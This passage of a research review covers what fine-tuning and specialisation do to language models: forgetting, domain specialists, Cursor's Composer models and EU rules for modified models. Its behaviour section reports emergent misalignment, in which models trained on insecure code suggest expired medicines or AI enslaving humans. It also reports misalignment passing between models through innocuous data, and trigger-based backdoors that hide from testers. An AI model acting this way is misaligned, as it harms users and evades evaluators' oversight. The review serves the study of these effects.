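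Suppression looks less impressive on the medical questions in the same table. When their losses on papers had caught up, the token-filtered and suppressed models were about equally far behind on these questions, although the first had trained on 0.18 million tokens and the second on 1.58 million. In longer runs, up to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, suppression lost its advantage over token filtering on the questions, though the suppressed models stayed behind the document-filtered ones to the end. Suppression therefore makes medicine harder to relearn, but the factor of 20 applies to predicting papers, not to medical skill.

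Benchmark scores can mislead too. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology documents that a language model had filled with deliberate errors, expecting this to make the real subject harder to learn. The documents often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the models picked up enough biology vocabulary from them to guess better.

The choice between loss and benchmark scores can't fully explain the differing results, because Shilov and colleagues also used loss, and their model trained without biology still needed 85 million tokens of it to catch up with the unfiltered model. That is about 60% of the biology in the unfiltered model's pretraining, which was only about 137 million tokens. When they also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, the filtered model needed 92 million tokens. A model that had trained on all the articles and then undergone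 unlearning needed 13 million.

The likely explanation is that the unfiltered models differed in how familiar they were with the test material. The unfiltered Wikipedia model had trained on the same kind of article it was tested on, so the filtered model could catch up only by learning biology. The unfiltered model in *DETER* had trained on web pages but was tested on research papers. Retraining on papers teaches their style as well as their content, so a filtered model can make up for missing medical knowledge by getting better at the style. The filtered model with a billion weights matched the target after only two or three training steps, which is enough to adjust to a style but hardly enough to learn medicine.

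The filtered model also had little to relearn. Before retraining, its loss on medical papers was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, so it gave each token about 81% as much probability. It had kept most of its knowledge of biology, and medical papers are full of ordinary scientific English and statistics. Rathi and Radford found that even token-filtered models could tell medical words from others almost as well as an unfiltered model. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* require specialised facts, and general biology helps much less with those.

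Model size doesn't seem to explain why the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining for so long. In *DETER*, larger filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens to catch up than smaller ones, although they had seen far more text in pretraining. Rathi and Radford also found that the retraining a filtered model needs, as a share of pretraining, falls as models grow. If this trend continues beyond the sizes they tested, restoring a model with 6.9 billion weights should take a smaller share of its pretraining than restoring a small one, and the share should be smaller still for larger models.

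## Studies of released models: what specialisation has gained and cost in practice

Tests of retrained models that people have released and used show what happens with the data and settings developers actually chose, whereas laboratory experiments try to isolate one cause at a time, usually in small models. Most of the released models tested kept most of the original models' general knowledge, and larger ones tended to lose less. The gains are harder to judge, because many come from drawing out abilities the original model already had, and some of the most impressive figures come from companies with a product to sell.

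Such comparisons are weak evidence about causes, since two released models usually differ in many ways, including their data, training method and length of training. For example, DeepSeek and Alibaba each trained a new model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model. On a broad set of questions, DeepSeek's version did better than the original and Alibaba's did far worse, but the scores alone can't show which part of either company's training was responsible.

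### Forgetting, question by question

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of parent and derived models on close to 100 subjects. In the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, answers to 7.6% of the questions went from right to wrong after retraining (forgetting) and answers to 6.2% went from wrong to right (backward transfer), so its average score would show a loss of only a point or two.

Some of these changes are luck. The formula for the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is:

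(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

Here a is the score before training, b is the score afterwards and k is the number of options. Suppose the score on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no question goes from wrong to right, so the model seems to have forgotten 10% of the questions. Before training, it got 20% wrong, which implies that it guessed about another 6.7% correctly (0.2 / 3). Multiplying 6.7% by the 30% it gets wrong afterwards gives 2%, and subtracting that from 10% gives a corrected figure of 8%. Harmon and colleagues print "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't follow from their formula.

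The effect of luck may be larger than 2 points, though. The formula assumes that a question the model guessed correctly the first time is no more likely than any other to be wrong the second time. But a model that had to guess once will probably have to guess again, with a 75% chance of being wrong. If it has to guess again on every question it first got right by luck, luck accounts for 5% of the questions.

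The table shows some of the corrected averages from the 2025 version of the paper, as percentages of questions. Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on a wide range of requests so that it learns to follow instructions.

| Derived model | Further training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Continued pretraining on code | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Continued pretraining on mathematics | 12.9 | 6.3 |
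| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning, mainly through RL | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning, through SFT | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning, through SFT | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| LIMO-32B | Reasoning, small dataset | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | Reasoning, large and broad dataset | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 14B | Reasoning about code, large dataset | 14.9 | 5.8 |
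| OpenMath2 8B | Mathematics, large dataset | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. By this standard, specialising in code through continued pretraining caused low forgetting on average, and specialising in mathematics caused moderate forgetting. Neither improved performance much in other subjects. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gained only about 2% of the questions in both science and technology and the liberal arts.

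Reasoning training brought much larger gains when it started from a model that had only been pretrained, particularly in mathematics and logic. DeepSeek's Llama model gained 35.0% of the mathematics questions and 28.9% of the logic questions. Much of this is probably elicitation, meaning that training drew out abilities the parent models already had, because those models had not been trained to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 8B gained 19.3% of the mathematics questions from instruction tuning alone.

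QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B share a base model and have nearly identical average scores, although the first was trained mainly with RL and the second mainly with SFT. Harmon and colleagues found the two methods similar enough to discuss together. In the audit by Huan and colleagues, SFT did more damage than RL, but mainly on tests of conversation and following instructions, so the two findings may not conflict.

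The breadth of the data may matter more. The OpenThinker models, which were trained on a broad mix of subjects, mostly forgot less than the Nemotron code models, which were trained on a narrow one. But the two families also differ in other ways, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results of training on large reasoning datasets.

The evidence on model size is cleaner, because some developers used one recipe at several sizes. In the s1.1 family, a later version of s1, forgetting fell from 7.7% with 7 billion weights to 5.3% with 14 billion and 3.9% with 32 billion. Larger models guess on fewer questions, so luck may explain part of this trend.

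Differences of about one percentage point mean little. INTELLECT-2, a model trained further with RL, forgot 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%. It didn't improve much even at the mathematics it was trained on, so Harmon and colleagues suspect that it had hardly changed from its parent model.

### Which knowledge disappeared

The averages include some large losses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed 20.0% forgetting on the liberal arts questions, which include history, law and psychology, compared with 7.0% for the code model of the same size. More surprisingly, the mathematics model showed 7.5% forgetting on the mathematics questions and a gain of only 4.3%. Training on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text is very unlikely to have made it worse at mathematics in general, so part of the measured loss probably comes from how it answered the test.

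DeepSeek's later training of the same model gives a rough check on whether the other knowledge was still there. The figures below come from the tables by Harmon and colleagues and estimate the share of questions each model could answer without guessing:

| Model | Science and technology (%) | Liberal arts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, the general parent | 56.5 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.7 | 49.5 |
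| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.3 | 56.2 |

DeepSeek's training more than reversed the loss in science but recovered only about a quarter of the loss in the liberal arts. Some of the scientific knowledge was therefore probably still in the model but hidden, although longer reasoning can also make up for missing facts, and DeepSeek's examples may have supplied some of those facts. Reasoning helps less with recalling a date or the name of a treaty, which may be why the liberal arts recovered less.

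The "culture" category had some of the highest forgetting, up to 29.0% after reasoning training. But in the 2025 version it contained only two tests, one on sport and one on recommending films. The "knowledge" category, which also showed large losses, included a test of counting objects. These results are therefore weak evidence that reasoning training makes models forget culture or general knowledge in particular.

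Averaging a derived model's weights with its parent's takes little compute and is one way to try to recover what the derived model lost. A similar blend repaired much of the damage in Abro and Tahir's small experiments, but averaging worked poorly on these released models. Mixing in even a little of the parent made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenThinker3-7B worse, and the blended OpenThinker3-7B often repeated itself without ever giving an answer. Only OpenThinker-7B improved, and only slightly. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the weights of the models they studied had moved further from the parents than is usual in such experiments.

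### Why knowledge tests show less damage

Harmon and colleagues list ten earlier papers on forgetting in language models and rate the forgetting in seven of them as high. They found much less forgetting themselves, partly because they studied recipes that developers had chosen to release rather than sequences of tasks set up to study forgetting, and partly because of how they asked the questions.

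Their main tests were multiple-choice, and they prompted each model to answer in the right form. They gave models that had only been pretrained several solved examples to copy, and told instruction-tuned models to end with the word "Answer" and a letter. When they gave the code models the ordinary chat prompt without solved examples, apparent forgetting was much larger. A code model asked who was president of the United States may reply and then add a block of code, which sometimes contains another answer. A marking program can struggle to find the name in such a reply, even if the model can answer correctly.

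The Nemotron code models had a similar problem. When the options were numbers, they tended to give the number instead of the letter they were told to choose. In the 2026 version, Harmon and colleagues used another language model to help find such answers. This makes the test a better measure of a model's knowledge, but it hides faults that users would notice. The nutrition models that answer a greeting with a carbohydrate value might still score well on such a test.

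Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) used a set of tests called CapTrack to measure habits as well as knowledge in models with up to 80 billion weights. Besides forgetting facts, the models showed pronounced changes in their default behaviour and in how well they coped with variations in a task. Instruction tuning caused the largest changes. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, changed models less and sometimes restored part of what they had lost. No remedy for forgetting worked for every model.

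### Medical, financial and industrial specialists

Early results for specialised models in medicine were disappointing. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. To keep the comparison fair, they chose the best prompt for each model separately. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models were better in only about 12% of the comparisons and worse in about 38%, with no clear difference in the rest. General models have probably already been trained on much of the public medical literature, so further training on it may add little.

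These models are now old. For a buyer deciding whether a specialised model is worth its cost, comparing it with the best general model available is now more useful than comparing it with its parent.

Finance provides a recent claim that it can. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, describe a model that the investment firm Bridgewater trained with Thinking Machines, whose Tinker service it used for the fine-tuning. They tested models on six kinds of document filtering, such as deciding whether a news article would interest an investor or where the standard text in an email begins. Five general models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave these average accuracies, in per cent:

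| General model | Simple prompt | Prompt written by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 47.2 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 47.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.5 | 78.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 45.6 | 78.0 |

Su and colleagues report that their model, trained on labels from Bridgewater's experts, did better than every general model they tested and cost much less to run. Both organisations have an interest in this result, and outsiders can't easily check it because the labels are private. It is still believable, because the right answer on several of these tasks is whatever Bridgewater's investors would say. For example, an article headed "Trump insists Greenland is his" counts as irrelevant to US markets, while a report of a fall in share prices after a tariff threat counts as relevant. A general model can't reliably match these judgements unless someone describes the firm's preferences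 or trains the model on examples.

The expert prompts raised GPT 5.5's accuracy by 29.7 points without any training, which left at most 21.8 points for fine-tuning to add. A company that compares its fine-tuned model with a general model given only a simple prompt will therefore greatly overstate the gain from training.

In *Industrial-Instruction*, Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) collected 906 public technical documents from the manufacturer Panasonic and had a language model turn them into about 13,600 multiple-choice questions with source passages. Fine-tuning small open models on these raised accuracy on held-out questions from 28.5% to 42.0%. The models improved both with and without retrieved passages in the prompt, so they didn't only get better at searching supplied text.

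The same process generated the training and test questions, so some of the gain may come from learning how that process phrases questions and wrong answers. All the fine-tuned models had fewer than ten billion weights, so the gain doesn't show that a small specialised model would beat a current general model with the same documents in its prompt.

Forgetting depended on which model generated the training data. Bakhtiari and colleagues made one version of the dataset with Claude Opus 4.6 and another with an open Qwen model. Training on the Claude version left scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, essentially unchanged, while training on the Qwen version lowered them slightly. The Claude version cost about a hundred times as much to produce. MMLU is multiple-choice, like the training data, so it is unlikely to reveal damage to the models' ability to hold a conversation.

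### A derived model with more training than its parent

Most of the specialists covered so far received far less training than their parents. Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, is an exception. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names its parent as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said Cursor had access under an authorised commercial partnership.

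Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on data that was mostly code, then used RL on realistic programming tasks. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model was used to train Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute for its own training as Moonshot had used for Kimi K2.5 (0.75 / 0.25).

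The successor, Composer 2.5, took retraining further. Cursor says it started from the same checkpoint. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, from the news site The Decoder, reports that by Cursor's account 85% of the total compute went into additional training, which would be about 5.7 times the compute used to train the parent. By comparison, the extra text used to train Code Llama was 25% of the amount used to train its parent.

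The shares of compute come from the company itself, and reports of them differ. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives Robinson's figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which would be a different quantity. The share also depends on what counts as training. In RL, much of the compute goes to generating attempts, and leaving that out would make the share smaller.

The published scores are strong, but most of them also come from Cursor:

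| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 61.7 | – |
| CursorBench | 61.3 | 63.2 (version 3.1) |

The two models have the same parent model, so the rise of 6.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software in several programming languages, must come from Cursor's work. On CursorBench, which uses tasks from the company's own engineers, Composer 2 scored higher than Opus 4.6 (58.2) and lower than GPT-5.4 (63.9), according to The Decoder. Cursor trained the model inside the same software in which it tests and sells it, which is a sensible way to build a product but may favour Composer over other companies' models.

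A trial in the technical report may partly explain why the extra compute helped. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then trained each with the same RL. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards after RL. A model that knows more about the domain seems to get better results from RL. Similarly, the mathematical version of a small Qwen model outperformed the ordinary one after training on a single problem.

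Composer 2's results also bear on the dispute over whether RL adds abilities. During RL, the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model was reaching correct solutions it couldn't reach before. But the best score over a few attempts also rises when the model finds solutions often that it used to find rarely. If the chance of success per attempt rises from 2% to 30%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 15% to 94%. A pass@k test with hundreds of attempts would be more convincing.

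The headline tests cover only software, so they don't show what happened to the rest of Kimi K2.5's abilities. RL had side effects even within programming. Cursor noticed the model writing long chains of reasoning into code comments, or using only the terminal instead of its other tools, and added rewards to discourage such habits. Developers who correct side effects during training may release models with less visible damage than a fixed laboratory recipe would produce.

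Cursor says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, instead of building on another company's model, and using ten times as much total compute. Once a developer spends several times as much compute on further training as went into the original model, starting from that model saves only a small part of the total compute.

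## Behaviour experiments: narrow training that changes conduct on unrelated subjects

A model's abilities are what it can do when prompted in the right way, while its behaviour is what it tends to do when the prompt leaves the choice open. For example, most coding models can write a program with a security hole but rarely do so when a user just asks for a program. The habits that Cursor discouraged in Composer 2, such as reasoning inside code comments, were faults of behaviour rather than ability, since the model could clearly program.

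Behaviour seems to transfer between unrelated subjects more readily than ability. Training a model on a few thousand examples of insecure code can make it give dangerous answers to questions about boredom or marriage, while training on mathematics rarely teaches a model anything new about a distant subject. The comparison is loose because researchers measured the two with different tests. The comparison also favours behaviour, because a pretrained model can already write hostile text, so fine-tuning only has to make that text more likely.

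### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues, who first reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and describe it again in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. None of the answers mentioned the flaw.

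The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones, 20% of the time on harmless questions unrelated to code. It told a bored user to look for expired medicines and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. Among other fine-tuned models, the rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

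Three control datasets did not have this effect. One paired similar requests with secure code. Another contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The third trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which it then did without becoming hostile elsewhere. The second control is the most informative because only the requests differed, so the insecure code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the answers matters, since giving a user flawed code seems malicious when the assistant hides the flaw but not when the user asked for it.

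Training on data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 15,000 lists of numbers generated by a model instructed to be evil. The training data left out those instructions, but the resulting model still gave some misaligned answers.

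### Doubts about the rates

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the format of the prompt. The model trained on number lists was most misaligned when the question had the same layout as its training data. Asking for answers in the form of Python code raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. Ordinary questions can therefore miss the problem. The results also mean that part of the misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data in form, even though they differ in subject.

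Insecure code and misaligned replies are sometimes hard to tell apart. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had only been pretrained, it answered every question with code, so they had to place the questions inside a web application. One possible answer was a script that displays "join my cult", which is both insecure code and a misaligned reply.

Nonsense answers miscounted as misaligned shouldn't explain the 20% in the main experiments, because a language model scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. Nonsense may explain more in a different experiment they cite, which used incorrect answers written by people, because misalignment there was closely tied to incoherence.

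The 20% is also an average over eight questions the researchers chose, some of which invite extreme answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. It doesn't mean a fifth of ordinary conversations would go wrong. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, the rate on the same questions stayed below 10% throughout training. Outsiders can no longer repeat the strongest results, because OpenAI has stopped offering fine-tuning for its GPT-4 models.

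### Spread by task and subject

The early experiments mostly varied the subject of the questions. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, also varied the task. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one). For each of the 12 combinations, they fine-tuned a copy of a model on 4,100 harmful answers and tested it on all 12. They did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

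In all three models, misalignment stayed substantial when the subject changed and the task did not, and usually weakened sharply when the task changed. The choice of training task also affected how far misalignment spread. These are average rates over the 12 combinations, in per cent:

| Model | Trained on advice | Trained on tutoring | Trained on critique | Trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
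| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.6 | 69.4 | 56.7 | 22.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 52.3 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 24.2 |

For OLMo, the average varied by up to 38.5 points across tasks but by at most 2.4 points across subjects, from 45.5% for sport to 47.9% for finance.

These rates exclude refusals. If a model refuses 40 of 100 requests and gives 12 harmful answers to the others, its rate is 20% instead of 12%. The requests were ordinary, though, so the models probably refused few of them.

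Results for single combinations are less tidy. The next table comes from a related experiment in which a misaligned model trained a fresh copy of its own parent. Askin and colleagues found the same general pattern there. The rates are in per cent:

| Model | Subject and task of the harmful training | Same subject and task | Same task, other subject | Same subject, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
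| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medical advice | 85.8 | 63.5 (financial advice) | 18.0 (medical summaries) |
| Qwen3-14B | Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 45.2 (financial tutoring) | 74.8 (medical advice) |

The Llama model fits the rule, but the Qwen model was misaligned more often when giving medical advice than in medical tutoring, the task in which its teacher had been misaligned. Askin and colleagues point out that both tasks let a model tell the user what to do. A request for advice also usually leaves more room for harm than a request for a summary. When another model graded new requests by how much room they left, those with more room drew misaligned answers more often. So part of the difference between tasks comes from the test questions rather than from how misalignment spreads.

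An artificial version of the experiment removes this problem. Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on sequences of symbols, using several tasks that each had two valid answers. In one task, the model could give either the last item or the first. They trained the model to prefer one kind of answer everywhere, then trained it for ten steps to give the other kind on one task in one domain. On that task, the newly trained answer became 84 to 93 percentage points more common in all five domains, even one that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. On the other tasks, the increase ranged from 0 to 78 points. Neither kind of answer is harmful, so a change can spread within a task without the model having any notion of good or bad conduct.

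### A shared direction or lost safety training

One explanation is that a model represents many kinds of bad conduct in a similar way, so training on one kind strengthens them all. Betley and colleagues cite several groups that found "directions" that raise or lower misalignment. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to the model's internal state, which researchers can add or subtract while the model runs. One group found that training on insecure code strengthens a feature it calls a "toxic persona", which then becomes active on questions unrelated to code.

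This would explain why bad medical advice and insecure code have similar effects, and why the teaching version of the code had none. But a single direction probably doesn't account for the whole effect. In the artificial experiment, adding one direction to the original model reduced its preferred answers from 96% to 23%, but subtracting it from the retrained model only raised them from 55% to 64%. Retraining must have changed something else too, at least in this small model.

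Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This may contribute, but it can't fully explain the effect. Training on insecure code, but not on secure code, also caused misalignment in the model that had only been pretrained and so had no safety training to lose. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, which would be surprising if their safety training had simply worn away.

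### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. An independent replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), describes the method. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They filter out everything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model, which starts from the same parent model, on 10,000 of the lists. A control student trains on lists from a model that wasn't given the instruction. The researchers then ask both students to name their favourite animal.

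The replication confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, although the effect was reversed for a few animals, including dogs and tigers. With politicians as the trait, one student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Lists of chess moves also produced the effect, though less strongly than lists of numbers. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the panda teacher's lists from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

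Training on ordinary prose can also change a model's preferences on unrelated subjects. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), teacher models paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. After student models trained on the paraphrases, their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, but for wolves by only about 2. The result for owls could have been chance.

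The shared parent matters because of how training changes weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the parent's by a small change *d*. On any text, its outputs then differ from the parent's by about J*d*, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student that starts from the parent and takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by ηJᵀJ*d*. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is:

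d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any text moves the student towards the teacher's change or leaves it where it was. A student from a different parent has a different J, so the argument no longer holds. The argument fits a fine-tuned teacher best, because a teacher with only an added instruction has the same weights as the parent. It doesn't establish how far the student moves, so it can't predict which traits will show. Askin and colleagues mention at least one report of transfer between models with different parents.

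### Dependence on LoRA and the prompt

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. They found that it was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank, which differed between animals, and absent when all the weights could change. The LoRA adapter's limited capacity may push the model towards a shortcut that reproduces the teacher's numbers and its preference together.

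The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when training and testing used the same system prompt. When the test left the prompt out, the share was 12.9%. For cats and eagles, switching on the LoRA add-on only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt recovered most of the effect.

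These results are good evidence that preferences learned from number lists are unstable, but weaker evidence about misalignment. Askin and colleagues found strong transfer of misalignment in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues found no transfer of animal preferences. However, Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, and they trained their students mostly on open-ended answers, which can carry more of a teacher's character than numbers.

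Askin and colleagues trained students in three ways, after filtering the teachers' answers to remove harmful ones. The first was SFT on the filtered answers. In full distillation, the student matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored the tokens. The average misalignment rates, in per cent, were:

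| Model | Teacher | SFT | Full distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |

Earlier experiments found that training on a model's own text usually protects its other abilities, but here it transferred more misalignment than SFT did. On-policy distillation makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, so the teacher can change the student's conduct without writing any of the training text. Removing harmful answers from the student's text made almost no difference.

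### Effects on measured ability

After Llama student models were trained on a misaligned teacher's mathematics solutions, their misalignment rate on medical and sports questions averaged 25.6%, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The solutions contained no medicine or sport, so they can't have taught the students anything about either subject, and the training instead changed how the students used knowledge they already had.

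Misalignment is also easy to reverse. Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned Llama models using an unaltered copy of the parent model as the teacher, and the average misalignment rate fell from 75.3% to 0.4%. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on good answers from almost any one of the 12 combinations had a similar effect, regardless of which harmful training the model had originally received. The models had apparently retained the ability to behave well, much as models in the forgetting experiments had retained the hidden facts.

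None of these experiments shows that narrow training gives a model knowledge or skill in an unrelated subject, but they add to the earlier cases in which a change of behaviour distorted a test of ability. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, training on a teacher's number lists lowered the share of valid answers to the animal question from about 99% to 50%, although the student could still name an animal. Similarly, a model that has learned to give bad medical advice might fail a medical exam that it has the knowledge to pass.

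Good exam results don't show that a model's behaviour is unchanged, and even a test of behaviour can miss a problem. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a certain trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would see nothing wrong.

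## Rules and controls for derived models

Laws and safeguards usually apply to a particular model, but anyone who can change a model's weights can turn it into a different one. The original developer may have tested the model for dangerous abilities and trained it to refuse harmful requests. A short fine-tuning run can undo that training and make the test results out of date. Lawmakers therefore have to decide when a changed copy counts as a new model and who is responsible for it.

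In the European Union, a company that retrains someone else's model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the parent model. The rule is simple and exempts almost everyone who fine-tunes, but it is a poor guide to how much a model has changed, because some of the largest changes described above used less than a thousandth of the parent's compute.

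### The one-third threshold

The EU's main law on AI places duties on "providers" of general-purpose models, which are roughly the companies that develop such models and put them on the European market. The EU AI Act recognises that people may fine-tune a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when the person who does so becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that the Act associates with the most advanced models). The Commission's indicator of a significant change is the compute used for the modification:

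| What the modifier knows | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| The parent's training compute, at least roughly | A third of that compute |
| Only that the parent has systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Only that the parent is another general-purpose model | A third of 10²³ FLOP |

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

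A modifier who can't find out or estimate the parent's compute usually faces a lower threshold, because most parents were trained with more compute than the minimum for their class. For example, pretraining a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³, for a modifier who knows or can estimate the figure, and 3.3 × 10²², about seven times lower, for one who can't.

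According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, an earlier draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Continued pretraining of the same model on 100 billion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is over the draft threshold but only 2% of the final one, so the change exempted a lot of substantial retraining.

A modifier above the threshold has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data, but it doesn't have to do this for the whole model. The duties are much heavier if the parent has systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

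The threshold applies only when someone other than the original developer fine-tunes a model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), fine-tuning by the original developer, or on its behalf, never produces a new model, whether it happens before or after release. Meta made both Llama 2 and Code Llama, so under these rules Code Llama would have counted as the same model as Llama 2 however much compute Meta had added. Composer 2 is the clearest example of an outsider's model that exceeds the threshold. By Cursor's figures, it took about three times as much compute as its parent, which is nine times the threshold.

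The result can also depend on what counts as training compute. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. To assess systemic risk, it counts nearly everything that improves the model's capabilities, including the generation of private training data that the developer later discards. It is unclear whether the attempts a model generates during RL belong in the narrower total. Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%, so a modifier that reports using 30% of the parent's compute could have used anything from 21% to 39%, even if the parent's figure is exact.

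### Enforcement and changes in 2026

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

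The EU also amended the Act in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The thresholds above come from the Commission's document of 18 July 2025, which it has promised to review as technology and the market change. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, exactly a year later, which could be a mistake or a sign of a newer version.

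A company below the threshold may still have duties under other parts of the Act. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system designed for a low-risk use that someone repurposes for a high-risk one. These rules cover the whole product and its use, so they can apply even if nobody has changed the model's weights.

### California and New York

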